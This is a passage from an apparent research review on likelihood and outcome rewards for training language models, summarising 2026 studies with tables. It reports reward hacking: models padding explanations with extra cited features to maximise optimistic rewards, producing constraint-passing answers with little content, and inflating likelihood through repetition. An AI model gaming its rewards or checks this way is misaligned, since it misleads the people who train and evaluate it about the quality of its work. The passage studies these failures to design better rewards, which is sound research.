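They trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each reward. The model scored 0.731 before this training. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

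| Reward used in training | Selection error | True score after training | Steps with no training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 137 |
| Whether the cited features suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 75 |

The reward for the decision alone couldn't distinguish a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. Almost every output soon had the right decision, so all rewards in a group were equal and provided no training signal. The explanations did not measurably change in this run, since the drop from 0.731 to 0.714 is within the margin of error, but training on the exact score showed that the model could do much better. In one replication, however, a run with the decision-only reward ended 0.094 below the exact control.

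The other two rewards had smaller selection errors but did more damage. Both give the maximum score to an explanation that cites nearly every feature, so the model learned to pad its explanations. With the sufficiency reward, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the reward reached 0.940 on unseen rule sets while the true score fell. Arunkumar and colleagues call such rewards optimistic because they score explanations above their true value. Across their original runs, optimistic rewards lowered the true score 2.3 times as much as pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking that reached the update.

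The sufficiency reward also did damage in all ten replication runs, and the effect exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096 in these runs, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and five planned attempts to explain the difference failed.

None of these experiments used a likelihood reward, and citing features of a rule list is a much narrower task than reasoning about a medical case. The main problem still applies, because a likelihood reward also depends only on how probable the reference answer is after the trace. It scores a faulty trace too high if the trace reaches the reference, and a sound trace too low if the trace would lead to different wording. If the results on access rules generalise, the faulty traces are the greater concern, although researchers testing likelihood rewards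 have mostly studied wording.

A likelihood reward would rarely give every trace in a group exactly the same score, so training would not stop in the same way, but it might continue on differences that mean little. If all eight traces lead to the right answer, and the reference answer's probability ranges from 0.97 to 0.99, the highest reward may go to the trace that states its result most plainly. GRPO would enlarge these differences unless a filter like RLPR's dropped the question.

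The title of *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning traces. The paper also reports that supervised fine-tuning made concrete intermediate steps and explicit calculations more common in traces, as judged by a language model. So one remedy may be to train on good traces and also reward the answers that follow them.

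### Rewarding the steps

Zhong and colleagues object that outcome rewards, including likelihood rewards, let a model take shortcuts through flawed logic. Their method, P2S, shows the policy the question and the reference answer and has it write several sample solutions. It keeps the solution that makes the reference answer most probable. P2S then divides each ordinary reasoning trace into steps. It rewards a step if the trace so far makes some remaining part of the kept solution more probable than a masked copy of the trace does, and it gives later steps more weight.

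This gives feedback on the reasoning steps as well as the answer, but it doesn't fully address the objection. The policy writes candidate model solutions with the answer in view, and the likelihood of that answer determines which one is chosen. A weak argument that states the answer clearly could therefore become the standard for judging the steps in other traces. P2S also uses the step reward only when every answer in the group is wrong, and otherwise uses the answer reward, so it doesn't check the steps of a faulty trace that happens to reach the right answer.

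Zhong and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on medical questions and on DROP, a set of reading questions that require arithmetic or sorting. Three language models judged the answers.

| Training | DROP | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| RLPR | 67.6 | 22.9 |
| VeriFree | 63.3 | 22.2 |
| P2S | 70.7 | 24.3 |

Removing the step reward lowered the DROP result to 68.4%. Keeping it but choosing the model solution at random lowered the result to 66.2%, so poor examples of reasoning were worse than none. Feedback on steps therefore seems to help the model find right answers when all its attempts fail. The evaluation scored only final answers, so these results don't show that the model's traces became more valid.

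*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes a more suitable test, though for other scores. It compares only traces that led to correct answers and has a language model grade each one separately. The grader is given neither the reference answer nor the name of the score that selected the trace, and it is instructed not to repair gaps or infer correctness from a confident style. The same test would show whether likelihood rewards are higher for sound traces when all the traces reach the correct answer. A language-model grader can still miss errors, so mathematicians or other experts would need to check a sample.

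### What goes wrong when a model's own text is scored

Some related methods reward the policy for writing text that is probable under a language model. Their failures partly apply to likelihood rewards with a fixed reference.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied requests with an extra constraint that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. Training on the constraint alone produced answers that passed the check but had little content. The researchers therefore added a bonus of up to 0.1 for answers to which the starting model assigned a high probability, given the request without its constraint. They computed the bonus from the average log-probability per token. The table shows the results for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, with quality on a scale from 1 to 10.

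| Training | Constraints met (%) | Quality | Average log-probability | Length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Constraint reward | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| With direct likelihood bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| With limited likelihood bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |

The direct bonus made the text far more probable but slightly worse, mostly because the model repeated itself. The share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%. After a model has written the same sentence several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, and every predictable token raises the average likelihood. Yoon and colleagues call this likelihood inflation. To prevent it, they give the bonus only within a normal range, from the likelihood of the starting model's answer to the constrained request up to that of its answer to the plain request.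 Any answer above the range gets no reward.

Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, found a milder problem in creative and professional writing. They rewarded each token by its log-probability under a model they had fine-tuned on good writing. Suppose three words could come next, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A policy that chooses them in these proportions gets an average reward of −1.03, but one that always picks the first gets −0.69. The average is highest when all the weight is on the most probable word. Over many tokens, this leads to safe, formulaic text, a tendency they call triviality bias.

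Despite this bias, the uncorrected reward beat supervised fine-tuning on eight of nine writing measures. But when language-model judges picked out exceptional sentences in 10,000 texts, the reward scored them slightly lower on average than ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues correct for this by giving extra credit to tokens that became more probable when they fine-tuned the model on good writing, with less credit if the token was already nearly certain. The correction improved all nine measures, though language models judged those too.

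### What carries over to a fixed reference

The policy can't directly inflate the likelihood when the scored text is a fixed reference, because it can't make that text longer or more repetitive. Assigning high probability to a wrong answer doesn't raise the reward either, because it makes the reference less probable.

A policy can also repeat its guess in the trace until the same answer is almost certain to follow. The probability reward favours this when the guess is the likelier candidate, as in the choice between 12 and 15, even though the reasoning hasn't improved. The log-probability reward discourages it by penalising overconfidence.

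The argument behind triviality bias carries over more directly. If the probabilities of the answer after each trace stay fixed, the expected likelihood reward is also a weighted average, this time over traces, so putting all the weight on the single best trace maximises it. The same is true of a verifier's reward, but all traces that always lead to a correct answer tie for best, so the policy can keep several approaches. Such ties are rare with a continuous reward, because two equally valid proofs will almost never make the reference exactly equally probable. Optimisation then favours one of them, even if they differ only in wording. Whether this narrows a policy in practice depends on how strongly and how long it is trained.

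Safe but empty traces can also earn a high reward when much of the reference is easy to predict. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the policy stopped revising paragraphs, and in VR-CLI, the policy gave generic writing advice. Both policies' traces made a large part of the fixed reference probable without solving the task.

Limiting the reward to a normal range, as Yoon and colleagues do, would be harder to justify here. A sound calculation should make a short reference almost certain, so an upper limit would penalise success. With a long reference, a very high likelihood might mean that the trace contains a full draft of the answer. But a draft can be excellent work, and a likelihood reward can't distinguish a draft the policy reached by reasoning from one that reproduces familiar text.
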